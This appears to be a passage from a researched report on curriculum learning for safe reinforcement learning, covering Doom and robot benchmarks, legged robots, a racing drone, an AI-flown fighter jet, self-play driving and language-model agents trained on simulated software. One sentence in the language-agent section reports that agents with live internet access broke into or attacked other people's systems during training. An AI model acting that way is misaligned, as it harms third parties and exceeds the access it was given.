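The effect of the extra reward on total harm depends on how much work the agent does. The cost per point of reward fell from 0.58 to 0.26 in Remedy Rush and from 0.46 to 0.34 in Collateral Damage. A delivery robot with a similar improvement would cause less harm over a fixed number of deliveries, but about as much harm as before if it worked the same hours and made more deliveries.

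Some of the gain came from faster learning. Another 200 million steps of direct training closed about four fifths of the gap in reward in Collateral Damage and a little over half in Remedy Rush. Tomilin and colleagues also picked these two tasks out of six because PPOPID did much worse on their harder levels, which left a lot of room for a curriculum to help.

### Why direct training can make an agent too cautious

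Tomilin and colleagues say the curriculum helped partly by preventing overly cautious behaviour. An untrained agent causes a lot of harm and earns little reward, so it may learn to avoid the task before it learns to do it well.

Suppose an untrained delivery robot earns 1 point on a difficult trip and incurs a cost of 4. With a penalty weight of 2, the trip scores 1 − 2 × 4 = −7, so the robot does better by staying in its depot and scoring 0. A skilled robot might earn 10 points at a cost of 1, for a score of 8, but a robot that stays in the depot never acquires that skill. On an easier route, the untrained robot might earn 3 points at a cost of 1, for a score of 1. Driving then scores higher than staying in the depot, so the robot can keep driving and improve before it meets the difficult route.

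Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show the problem in a small grid world. The agent has to cross at least five squares of cold river to reach its goal, and the safety constraint allows no more than five. Two standard constrained algorithms learned to stay at the starting point.

Both algorithms found the direct crossing when the limit started high and tightened gradually, as in Zhang and Guo's method. The loose limit lets the agent wander through the river until it finds the goal, and the tightening limit then makes it shorten its route. In larger simulated tasks, this method produced finished agents that earned higher rewards than those trained under the strict limit throughout.

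The method allows more harm during training, so it suits simulators and other settings where violations are tolerable. Shperberg and colleagues also describe a version of the river task where a loose limit might be harmful, because the final limit allows only one river square. An agent would presumably first learn to cross the river and then have to abandon that route.

Excessive caution can be temporary. On the easiest level of Remedy Rush, Tomilin and colleagues mapped where the agent went during training. It wandered at random, then collected items greedily, then restricted its movements to reduce safety violations, and finally learned to collect many items while keeping violations within the limit. An agent on a harder level may stay in the cautious phase for much longer, because it has more to learn before moving around is worthwhile.

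Stricter penalties can make the problem worse. When Tomilin and colleagues made every violation end the episode or wipe out most of the agent's progress, agents trained to avoid violations mostly learned to do nothing, even on the easiest levels. The exception was a task in which the agent had to descend into a cave. An agent trained with one algorithm learned to reach the bottom without any damaging falls, probably because it earned some reward for every safe step down.

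The same problem may explain some very low costs in *CRAX*. On the hardest level of one task, a six-legged robot has to walk with four of its feet off the ground. Robots trained with five constrained algorithms had costs between 1.1 and 1.6, far below the limit of 25, but received almost no reward. These robots may have been too cautious, or the task may be close to impossible within the limit.

### When the curriculum helped in CRAX

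The *CRAX* comparison covered several constrained algorithms, again with equal amounts of training. The costs in the table come from the benchmark's main experiments, which used direct training, and the cost limit is 25.

| Task | Cost after direct training | Effect of the curriculum on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal: reach goals among hazards | 19 to 27 | No improvement |
| Reacher Reach: move an arm to a target around hazards | 21 to 25 | Better with every algorithm except PPOPID |
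| Walker Pathway: walk without stepping on hazards | 6 to 15 | Better |
| Humanoid Height: move forward under a low ceiling | 5 to 8 | Better |

Excessive caution plausibly explains the results on the last two tasks, where directly trained agents used only part of the permitted cost. With one algorithm, the walker's reward fell from about 8,970 on the easiest level to 2,080 on the hardest, although its cost was still only 14.8. A less cautious agent could earn more reward there and stay within the limit, even if its cost rose.

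Caution doesn't explain the improvement in Reacher Reach, because the directly trained agents were already close to the limit. The easier levels had fewer hazards, which may have helped the agents learn how to reach the target. PPOPID, which benefited from the curriculum in both Doom tasks, was the only algorithm that did not benefit here. A developer therefore can't assume a curriculum that works with one algorithm will work with another.

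*CRAX* also tested learning the task before the safety rules. Agents first trained on the hardest level with no constraints, then switched to a constrained algorithm for the second half of training. This helped only in Walker Pathway. In Reacher Reach, all but one of the algorithms produced agents that exceeded the cost limit, which suggests that these agents did not unlearn their unsafe habits in time.

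### Fewer collisions in unfamiliar rooms

*Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence of a curriculum reducing harm. A simulated robot had to navigate across rooms using laser sensors and no map. It earned 300 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for a collision, and otherwise gained or lost points as it moved towards or away from the goal. There was no separate cost limit, so the algorithm had no permitted level of harm to use up.

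The curriculum consisted of 1 million steps in a room with two obstacles, 2 million in a room with a U-shaped wall, and 3 million in a crowded final room. The directly trained robot spent all 6 million steps in the final room.

Marzari and colleagues tried two ways of carrying skills from one room to the next. In the first, they froze part of the neural network after each room, so that later training could not change it. By the final room, only the last of the three hidden layers could still change. In the second, they kept training the whole network.

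Marzari and colleagues tested the robots in the final room and in five new ones. With frozen layers, the collision rate was about 10 percentage points lower than with direct training, a reduction of nearly half. Without freezing, it was about 1 point higher than with direct training. The sequence of rooms was the same with and without freezing, so the curriculum alone did not make the robot safer. They suggest that freezing preserved earlier skills that later training would have altered. The robot with frozen layers also took longer routes, which kept it away from obstacles.

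They then used a verification program to check five rules for the robot's behaviour, such as "if there is an obstacle close on the left, go straight or turn right." Each rule covers a range of sensor readings, and the program estimates what share of that range leads the network to break the rule. The average share was 6.9% with freezing, 9.4% without freezing and 10.4% with direct training.

This check can find unsafe responses that never came up in the test runs, but it does not measure how often the robot will encounter the sensor readings that trigger them. That may be why the robot trained without freezing did slightly better on the rules than the directly trained one but slightly worse on collisions.

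### Safer training without a safer result

In *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, Toonen and Simão (2025) measured safety during and after training. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal around hazards, with a cost limit of 5. Six easier tasks led up to the target task. One curriculum changed tasks on a fixed schedule, while the other let the agent move on once it had completed the current task at a low enough expected cost in enough rounds of training.

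In a first test, with one of the easier tasks as the target, the fixed schedule reduced violation regret for most algorithms. The finished agents had about the same reward and cost as directly trained ones, although the curriculum agents had higher costs with two of the algorithms. Some agents were far from safe with either kind of training, with costs around 15, three times the limit.

Toonen and Simão then compared both curricula with direct training on harder tasks. With one common constrained algorithm, the adaptive curriculum had the lowest violation regret because it reduced the burst of violations at the start. This made training safer, but the finished agents were not clearly better than directly trained ones. They reached the goal within the cost limit about as often and earned slightly less reward.

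With two other algorithms, many agents never reached the target task because they never passed the tests for the easier tasks. As with SCG, low violation regret on easier tasks is little evidence that these agents would be safe on the target task.

### Few runs, simulated worlds and average costs

Results in reinforcement learning vary a lot from one training run to the next. *CRAX* measures this by training every algorithm 20 times on each of eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the average score in each direction with two runs, 40% with three, and 22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, which made the results look more certain than they were.

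Marzari and colleagues used three runs, and *HASARD* used five for most of its experiments. If the Doom results vary as much as those in *CRAX*, the threefold increase in Remedy Rush is too large to be chance, but the one-third increase in Collateral Damage could be chance.

A curriculum can also look good because the direct training it is compared with was poorly tuned. In one *CRAX* task, changing only the limit on how far the policy can move in one update raised an algorithm's reward from about 25 to 81, with almost no change in cost. This was a larger proportional gain than the curriculum achieved in Remedy Rush. A fair comparison would tune both kinds of training equally well.

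All these comparisons took place in simulation. Tomilin and colleagues say that an agent that does well in their Doom tasks would be far from capable of driving a car or assisting people. The rooms used by Marzari and colleagues had no moving obstacles, so their result provides little evidence of how a robot would behave around pedestrians.

Average cost also doesn't show whether harm comes from many minor incidents or a few serious ones. Suppose one delivery robot lightly bumps into somebody on five trips in 100, each with a cost of 1, and another causes one serious accident in 100 trips, with a cost of 5. Both have an average cost of 0.05 per trip, but most people would much prefer the first robot.

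*CRAX* scores each finished policy on only 128 episodes, so counting serious accidents separately would not be enough. Even if a policy had no serious accidents in those episodes, its true rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence.

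## What have robots, aircraft and cars trained this way shown?

Developers have moved agents from simulation to real legged robots, racing drones and a fighter jet, and have trained driving policies at very large scale in simulated traffic. In most of this work, the agent learned in simulation and its policy was fixed by the time it ran on the real machine, unlike the car in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, which learned on the road. Only the work on legged robots includes good tests of whether the order of training mattered.

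### A robot that walks without seeing

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 44 kilograms, to cross rough ground by sensing only its own joints and movements. As with Sorokin and colleagues' pavement robot, a teacher policy trained with exact knowledge of the surroundings, and a student policy learned to imitate it using the robot's own sensors.

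Both policies trained on simulated hills, steps and stairs that became harder as they improved. The curriculum favoured terrain on which the robot moved in the right direction at more than 0.2 metres per second between 50% and 90% of the time. Lee and colleagues then ran the student policy on real robots without training it further.

The simulator contained only rigid ground, but the real robots crossed mud, snow, loose rubble and thick vegetation. In an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, two of them completed four 60-minute missions without the walking policy failing. However, the robots were slow, averaging 0.45 metres per second on moss and 0.25 in vegetation, because they had to sense the terrain by touch. They would also walk off a cliff if an operator directed them to.

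### The rule for moving to harder ground

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues gave ANYmal a map of the ground around it and trained 4,096 simulated copies at once, all with the same policy. Each copy started in the middle of a square of terrain eight metres wide. Some squares were flat or randomly rough, while others had slopes, stairs or scattered obstacles. Slopes rose from 0 degrees at the lowest level to 25 degrees at the highest, and step heights rose from 5 to 20 centimetres.

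After each episode, the curriculum applied a simple rule to each robot:

- If the robot walked off its square, it moved up a level.
- If it covered less than half the distance that its target speed required, it moved down a level.
- If it completed the highest level, it moved to a random level, so that the policy kept practising on easier ground.

For example, a robot with a target speed of 0.3 metres per second should cover 6 metres in a full 20-second episode. It moves up if it passes the edge of its square, at least 4 metres away, and down if it covers less than 3 metres. Otherwise it stays at the same level.

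One success is weak evidence that a robot is ready for harder terrain, but a mistaken promotion in a simulator does almost no harm, and the rule soon reverses it. The robots' positions also show how training is going. After 500 policy updates, they could handle slopes and walk down stairs but still had trouble climbing stairs. After 1,000 updates, they had reached the highest level on every kind of terrain.

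The full training run took less than 20 minutes on one graphics card, while OpenAI's robot hand trained for months. In simulation, the trained policy succeeded almost every time on steps of up to 20 centimetres, close to the physical limit of the robot's legs.

Rudin and colleagues ran the policy unchanged on the real robot, which could walk up and down stairs but was less robust than in simulation. They had prepared the policy for sensor noise, varying friction and sudden pushes, but the map the robot built from laser scans was far from perfect, and this was the main problem. Most of the trouble came at high speeds, so they capped the real robot at 0.6 metres per second.

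### From separate skills to real rubble

Rudin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Parkour in the wild*, made both the sensing and the terrain more realistic before the robot left the simulator. They trained a newer ANYmal in three stages:

1. Nine separate policies each learned one skill, such as climbing, jumping or crossing stepping stones. Each had its own curriculum and a nearly perfect map of the ground.
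2. A single policy learned to imitate all nine, using images from four simulated depth cameras. The images had gaps and blurring like those from the real cameras.
3. This policy continued learning from rewards on the old obstacles, a parkour course and 15 new terrains made from 3D scans of rubble at search-and-rescue training sites.

The third stage made a large difference to success rates in simulation:

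| Terrain | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubble scans used in stage 3 | 11.9% | 99.1% |
| Rubble scans not used in training | 14.9% | 94.9% |
| Climbing down onto stepping stones, not used in training | 11.3% | 54.4% |

The last row shows that testing skills one at a time can miss failures that appear when skills are combined. The policy succeeded 99.7% of the time at climbing down and 98.8% of the time on stepping stones, but failed almost half the time when it had to do both at once. Further training, with 3% of the practice spent on both at once, raised its success rate on the combination to 92.4% and hardly affected the other terrains.

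The real robot then crossed piles of rubble that it hadn't seen in training. It coped with mud, rolling rocks and tall grass, but it often stumbled before getting over an obstacle and sometimes hit a table before ducking under it. It also used its knees for climbing, which wears out the motors faster. When it stood for a few seconds in front of a box that was too close for its cameras to see, it lost track of the box and walked into it.

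### Choosing tasks by learning progress

A ladder of levels works when designers know which tasks are harder. It is not obvious, however, whether walking slowly on stairs is harder than running on gravel. Li, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, combined five ranges of forward speed, six ranges of turning speed, five terrains and four levels into 600 tasks, and let the robot's progress decide what it practised:

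$$P(\text{task}) \propto e^{\,(R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{old}})/\beta}$$

*R*<sub>new</sub> and *R*<sub>old</sub> are the average rewards on a task in the latest two evaluations, and β controls how strongly the curriculum favours tasks on which the robot has made more progress. If β is 1 and the average reward has risen by 2 on one task and not at all on another, the robot practises the first about 7.4 times as often. Under this rule, as with learnability, the robot practises less on tasks that are too easy or too hard.

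The finished policy reached 2.5 metres per second on real stairs, slopes and gravel, and 3 on flat ground. The real map still became noisier at high speeds, so Li and colleagues added a final simulation stage in which a student policy with memory learned to cope with noisy maps.

The new speed of 2.5 metres per second is over four times the 2021 limit of 0.6, and a robot of the same weight carries about 17 times as much kinetic energy at that speed. As with the agents in *HASARD*, better training made the robot more capable without necessarily making it less dangerous. A developer who wanted a safer robot could run the new policy at the old speed.

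### Does the terrain curriculum itself help?

Rudin and colleagues said in 2021 that starting on easier terrain was essential but, unlike some other projects, they did not compare training with and without this curriculum.

Lee and colleagues trained the teacher policy five times with the adaptive curriculum and five times on randomly chosen terrain. Policies trained on random terrain succeeded significantly less often in tests and levelled off at a lower reward. They often met terrain that they couldn't cross, so their episodes ended early and they learned less.

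*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found a similar effect on a different robot. Without a curriculum, training was slower, varied more between runs and ended with a worse policy. When only the terrain curriculum was left out, the policy kept its penalties low but followed its target speed poorly, which resembles the excessive caution seen in the Doom tasks.

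In the 600-task experiment, the curriculum based on learning progress reached an 80% success rate within 1,500 training rounds. Most of the alternatives, which included choosing tasks at random, had not reached that rate after 3,000. In a simpler experiment on flat ground, a hand-made schedule that gradually raised the speed worked well at first, but the robot got worse at lower speeds once the schedule reached high ones.

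Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain*, trained a smaller robot, the Unitree Go2. Their method predicts where the current policy is likely to fail and picks training routes of moderate difficulty. In simulated tests of climbing onto platforms and down again, the resulting policy succeeded 94.5% of the time, compared with 39.6% for a policy trained on random routes. The random-route policy stopped improving early and could reliably climb only about 30 centimetres.

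Liu and colleagues also compared their method with a hand-made curriculum, using the hardest versions of four kinds of obstacle:

| Obstacle | Hand-made, 5,000 rounds | Hand-made, 50,000 rounds | Automatic, 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 94% | 82% | 98% |
| Gaps | 78% | 30% | 96% |
| Parkour | 81% | 62% | 47% |
| Hurdles | 93% | 89% | 96% |
| Average | 86.5% | 65.8% | 84.3% |

The automatic curriculum performed better at the end of training only because the policy trained with the hand-made one had deteriorated. Stopping the hand-made curriculum after 5,000 rounds would have given a slightly better average with a tenth of the training. But the hand-made curriculum always sent the robot along the same paths, and the policy adapted to them too closely. When the robot had to climb steps from many directions, it succeeded 58.7% of the time with the hand-made curriculum and 98.4%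 with the automatic one.

These comparisons are good evidence that a terrain curriculum produces a policy that falls or gets stuck less often. The weaker policies had stopped improving, so the curriculum did more than speed up training. However, the projects made these comparisons only in simulation, not on real robots.

### Swift: correcting the simulator with 50 seconds of flight

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, built Swift, a drone that raced three human champions around a course with seven gates. The human pilots flew by remote control, so a crash could break a drone but didn't endanger anybody on board. Swift's training and testing had four stages:

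1. The policy trained in simulation for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes.
2. It flew the real course three times, for a total of about 50 seconds, without learning. Cameras around the course told it almost exactly where it was.
3. Kaufmann and colleagues measured how the real flights differed from the simulation, added those differences to the simulator, and trained the policy there for another 20 million steps.
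4. The drone flew the course and raced using only its onboard sensors. The policy no longer changed.

Kaufmann and colleagues therefore introduced real-world conditions in two steps. In the second stage, the drone flew with real air and motors but did not have to rely on its own unreliable estimate of its position. They recorded the errors in that estimate during these flights so that the policy could train with those errors before it had to rely on the estimate.

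Swift won 15 of its 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. It lost eight races, almost a third of the total, after collisions, four with the opponent and four with a gate. In the other two losses it was slower. Human pilots sometimes slow down when they have a clear lead, but Swift had no information about its opponent and took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind. Its training also used a fixed penalty for crashes, not a separate cost limit.

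To test the correction, Kaufmann and colleagues ran several controllers in simulators with realistic errors in sensing, movement or both. Neither a policy trained only in an idealised simulator nor one trained with domain randomisation completed a lap, while the corrected policy succeeded in every setting. The other methods improved when they had access to the measured sensing errors, but only Swift's policy reliably finished the course. Correcting the policy a second time made almost no difference.

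Swift's results show the value of a little real data. They don't show whether an easy-to-hard order helps, because all the training used the same course and each simulated flight began at a random gate. The correction was specific to that course and drone. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift can fail if the lighting changes, and they did not train it to recover from a crash. The wheeled robot that Yu and Liu described in 2026 keeps updating a similar correction while it works.

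### An AI-flown fighter jet with pilots on board

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) moved from simulated to real aircraft in less than three years. According to DefenseScoop (2024), algorithms first went undefeated against a military pilot in simulated dogfights called the AlphaDogfight Trials. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers loaded their agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, in December 2022 and flew it several times over several days.

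The X-62A had made 21 test flights by September 2023. Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, says the team first built up safety with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to nose-to-nose attacks against a crewed F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which would have put them just over a second from meeting if that was their closing speed.

Two pilots sat in the X-62A throughout the dogfights. They could disconnect the AI independently but never had to during these fights, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the pilots also switched between agents to compare them.

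Officials would not tell Defense News how often the X-62A had won. They said the purpose was to show that they could test such agents safely. The evidence for that is encouraging but limited. Even 21 flights without a takeover would show, with 95% confidence, only that pilots have to take over on fewer than about 13% of flights. The flights also tested different versions of the software, because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code during the testing.

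The progression from defensive to offensive manoeuvres is a sequence of tests, so it provides little evidence about curricula for learning. The public results also include no comparison between agents trained in stages and agents trained directly for the final task. The programme does demonstrate a way to limit risk when a system first leaves the simulator, by starting with less dangerous manoeuvres and keeping an independent way to switch it off.

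According to DARPA's programme page, *ACE*, the demonstrations continued in 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the results are also meant to inform the Air Force's planned Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and that the Air Force expects to field more than a thousand of them within a decade. If those aircraft fly without a crew, they will need a different safeguard from the X-62A's.

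### Cars that learn from copies of themselves

In *self-play*, an agent trains with copies of itself. GIGAFLOW, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues described in 2025, applies this to driving. One policy controls all the simulated cars, cyclists and pedestrians and learns from rewards, without examples of human driving.

*TerraZero* (2026) explains why self-play can act as an automatic curriculum. As the policy improves, so does the traffic around it, and driving situations become more demanding without anyone designing them. The early stages may not be easy in every way, though, because policies early in training are also unpredictable.

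In a long simulated test, GIGAFLOW's cars drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in which they collided or left the road, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). The project described in that paper tried to build a similar system with different software, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu, but its policies did not perform as well. It also changed the training process, so its weaker results don't show that the original result was wrong.

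The larger problem is that the other road users in such a test are copies of the same policy. Suppose all the copies learn that the car on the left goes first at a narrow gap. They will never collide there, but a human driver who expects the opposite might hit one of them. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people, so it rewards the policy for behaving more like a model of human drivers. *TerraZero* notes that such methods may require a second model or keep the policy from finding better ways to drive than those in the recordings.

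Researchers have since made other parts of the simulation more realistic. GIGAFLOW's pedestrians and cyclists moved according to the same equations as its cars, while *SHRED* (2026) gives each group its own way of moving, rewards and goals. Earlier self-play drivers also received lists of positions and speeds, which no camera provides. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains on camera-like images instead, in a simulator that omits some detail so that it can run fast enough for billions of steps of practice.

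The 3-million-kilometre figure doesn't separate the effect of gradually improving traffic from the effect of a huge amount of practice. A fair test would train one policy among copies of itself that improve alongside it and another in traffic that is competent from the start, with the same number of training steps for both.

### Simulators that learn from video

The driverless taxi company Waymo (2026) says that its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously on real roads and billions of miles in simulation. It generates some of its simulations with a new neural network, the Waymo World Model, which produces the images and laser measurements that a car would record as it drove through a scene. The model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos.

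Engineers can change the road layout, the other road users or the weather, and request rare events such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. They can also replay a real trip with a different decision, for example to check whether a car that gave way could safely have gone ahead. Older simulators that reconstruct a recorded drive tend to produce distorted images when the car leaves the original route, but the new simulator can generate what the car would have seen.

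This goes beyond domain randomisation, which varies a fixed list of settings, but a realistic-looking scene can still behave wrongly. If the simulated car grips a flooded road too well, it will pass tests that a real car would fail. Waymo has few real drives through floods or tornadoes to check the simulation against, and the UN's credibility criteria for simulators matter most in such cases.

Waymo presents the simulator as a way to prepare its driving system for rare events and as a stricter safety benchmark. It does not describe an order of training stages or report how much the simulator has reduced accidents.

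### Stages of learning and stages of testing

| Project | Stages of learning | Stages of testing |
|---|---|---|
| ANYmal | Harder terrain, later with more realistic sensing | Simulation, then real terrain |
| Swift | One simulated course, then a corrected version of it | Real flights with external position data, then onboard sensors |
| X-62A | No curriculum made public | Simulated fights, then defensive and offensive flights |
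| GIGAFLOW | Traffic that improves with the policy | Simulation |
| Waymo World Model | No curriculum made public | Generated scenes, alongside driving on real roads |

Only ANYmal and GIGAFLOW clearly used a curriculum for learning, and only the work on legged robots measured the curriculum's effect. In the other projects, a simulator, a small amount of real data or a safety pilot may explain the success just as well. The simulator also provided most of the protection during training, whatever the order of the tasks.

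Legged robots are also the best candidates for the missing test on real machines, because a fall rarely does serious damage if the robot is on a safety line and people keep their distance. If a robot fell on 5% of real climbs after training with a curriculum and 10% after training without one, researchers would need roughly 430 climbs with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

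## Does the approach carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that carries out tasks by operating software. The delivery company might use one to read a complaint about a lost parcel, look up the order and pay a refund. Developers train many such agents by trial and error on practice versions of the software, much as they train robots in simulators. The skills that agents learn this way carry over to tasks they haven't practised, but there is much less evidence about safety. In 2026, agents with live internet access broke into or tried to attack other people's systems during training and testing.

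### An environment made of software

In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six small working apps for agents to use, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop. The state consists of the apps' contents, such as calendar events, and their appearance on screen. The agent observes a screenshot, sometimes with a text list of the buttons and fields, and acts by clicking, typing or scrolling. For a task such as adding milk to a to-do list, the agent earns a reward of 1 if the apps reach exactly the intended state and 0 otherwise. Many other agents never see a screen and instead call *tools*, which are functions with set inputs, such as one that takes an order number and returns the parcel's location.

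A robot's policy usually starts out random, but a language model has learned from a vast amount of text before its first episode. It may already know how to write a program that deletes files. Its most dangerous mistakes may therefore come later in training, when it is more capable, rather than at the start.

Training is also harder to keep separate from the real world for software agents than for robots. A simulated robot can't hit a real pedestrian, but a software agent sends the same kinds of command in training as in use, and only the network's restrictions keep those commands from reaching a real server.

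### Four gaps between practice and use

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that researchers are treating the unreliability of language-model agents as a new problem, though roboticists have studied the same problem for years. They group the differences between practice and use by the parts of a Markov decision process: observation, action, transition (how the environment responds to an action) and reward.

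Their main example is a gap in observation. Agents practise mostly on requests in English, but customers write in many languages. An earlier study of multilingual tool use, which Liu and colleagues cite, measured how often agents made faulty tool calls:

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
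| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

The agents often understood the request and chose the right tool, but entered a value in the customer's language where the software expected English. If a customer writes in Chinese that a parcel arrived damaged, the agent might enter the Chinese word for "damaged" in a field that accepts only the English word, and the refund fails. A promotion test in English would also have picked the wrong model for use in Chinese. Of the five models in the study, Granite made the fewest errors in English, but GPT-5, which ranked fourth in English, made the fewest in Chinese.

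A gap in action arises because practice environments usually offer a few clearly different tools, while a real company may have several that overlap. Liu and colleagues suggest testing for this gap by adding a decoy tool with the same name as the correct one but an empty or wrong description of its inputs. An agent that chooses by name alone will sometimes pick the decoy.

The transition gap concerns failures such as timeouts and incomplete replies, which simple practice environments leave out. If a refund request times out after the payment has gone through, an agent trained only on software that always works may wrongly report that the refund failed, or send the request again and pay twice.

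Finally, rewards in training often depend only on correct answers, while real use also takes time and money. An agent might use a paid tracking service for every parcel when a free one would do. According to Liu and colleagues, changes of this kind reduced performance more than any others in earlier tests.

Liu and colleagues recommend remedies from robotics, such as domain randomisation, but their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test them. Their four gaps also don't cover harm caused by the agent separately. If a practice environment contains nothing the agent could damage, the measured harm will be zero whatever the agent has learned.

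### Language models that play the environment

Building a working copy of a company's software takes a lot of engineering. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, avoid most of it by having another language model play the software. If the agent asks for a customer's details, the simulating model invents a plausible name, address and payment card. Their system, Simia, can train an agent in two ways:

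- The simulating model writes complete examples of an agent at work, and the agent learns to imitate them. For one set of tasks, Li and colleagues turned about 5,000 examples into 90,000.
- The agent acts by trial and error while the simulating model answers each tool call. At the end, the same model awards 1 point for success or 0 for failure.

Before training, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 23.8 on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated airline and shop enquiries. It scored 35.7 after imitating only the original examples and 49.3 after imitating the invented ones. Trial and error then raised its score to 51.0. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitation, and some of it may reflect the skill of the stronger models that wrote the examples. Trial and error added more on a set of office tasks, where it raised a different small model's score from 42.6 to 49.6.

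*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRUSTEE, a method in which a small, freely available model generates the tasks, simulates the customer and the tools, and scores the result. TRUSTEE also has a curriculum with difficulty levels from 1 to 100. Each attempt earns −1, 0 or 1. If the average for a round of training is above 0.5, the difficulty rises by 3, and if it is below 0, the difficulty falls by 3. An agent that started at level 1 would need at least 33 rounds averaging above 0.5 to reach level 100.

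At low levels, the agent gets detailed instructions, few tools and clear requests from expert users. As the difficulty rises, it chooses among up to ten tools, and the requests become vaguer. The judge also becomes stricter. At first it checks only whether the agent did what the user wanted, then whether it used the right tools, and finally whether it made anything up. With TRUSTEE, the agent therefore learns the task before the constraints, as the simulated robots of Freitag and colleagues did. For about half the tasks, the method picks some of the settings at random within the current difficulty, so that the agent doesn't become tied to one pattern, such as detailed instructions always coming with expert users.

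Tang and colleagues compared TRUSTEE with five other training methods, including trial and error with Simia. When the starting model had little experience with tools, TRUSTEE scored best on five of six groups of tasks. On conversations that needed several rounds of tool use, it raised the score from 0 to 7.88, which was 13 times the next-best method's score but still very low. The study compared complete training methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the curriculum.

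The results do support Tang and colleagues' argument that a simulator need not be accurate. An agent that learns to use a weather service has to choose the right tool, enter the right city and date, and read the reply correctly. It can learn all that even if the reported weather is wrong.

The argument is weaker for safety, which depends on what an action really does. If the simulating model replies "done" to a command that would have erased a customer's account, the agent learns nothing about the damage. TRUSTEE's scoring rule could also cause problems, because it gives a negative reward whenever an agent uses no tools. This stops the agent from learning to do nothing, but it would also punish an agent for rightly declining a request.

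### Working replicas

OpenApps runs real program code instead of having a model invent the apps' behavior, so the apps respond consistently and researchers can see everything an agent changes. Researchers can also vary the apps' appearance and content to make thousands of versions. OpenApps needs less than 10 megabytes of memory, while a full copy of a website can take more than 100 gigabytes.

Ullrich and colleagues used the apps to test seven finished agents on 15 simple tasks, in more than 10,000 runs. To create different versions of the apps, they changed the colours and fonts, translated the content into German, and added long, misleading or hostile text. Results were fairly stable within one version but varied between versions. Kimi-VL-3B's average success rate ranged from 4% to 63% across versions. Another agent was five times as likely to attempt nonexistent actions in some versions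 as in others. A promotion test that used only one version could therefore pass or fail the same agent depending on the version chosen.

The scoring also catches some harmful side effects. Suppose an agent books a flight as asked but also sends the customer's card details to a stranger. A test that checks only for the booking would count this as a success. OpenApps compares the complete state of the apps with the intended state, so it would count this as a failure if the message was sent within the apps. But it gives the same score of 0 to an agent that leaks card details and one that can't find the right button.

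*EnterpriseGym CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) introduces Corecraft, a much more detailed replica built for training. It simulates the customer support department of a fictional computer parts shop, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders, products and policies. It includes some of the untidiness of real company data. For example, one search tool returns at most ten results without warning that there may be more. When GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product, it got ten results, the earliest from 18 November, and treated the list as complete.

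Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, and a language model judges whether the agent has met them. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\text{criteria met}}{\text{all criteria}}$$

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a large open model, by letting it attempt each task 16 times, each time in a fresh copy of the shop. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. After the model had gone through the training tasks once, its pass rate on new tasks in the same shop rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. Its scores also rose on tests from other developers, by 4.5% on making several tool calls at once, 7.4% on the shop enquiries in τ²-Bench, and 6% to 7% on long tasks that involve many applications.

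Mehta and colleagues think that the variety and realism of the tasks and the quality of the scoring explain this transfer. But TRUSTEE's agents also improved on τ²-Bench after practising in a world that a small model generated as they practised. The two projects trained different models, so their gains are not directly comparable, but some transfer is evidently possible without a faithful replica.

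### Did these projects measure safety?

| Project | What the agent practises or is tested on | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Simia | Software played by a language model | Skill |
| TRUSTEE | Tasks, users and tools played by a language model | Skill |
| OpenApps | Six working apps in many versions | Reliability, including some side effects |
| Corecraft | Working replica of a shop's systems | Skill, including following company rules |

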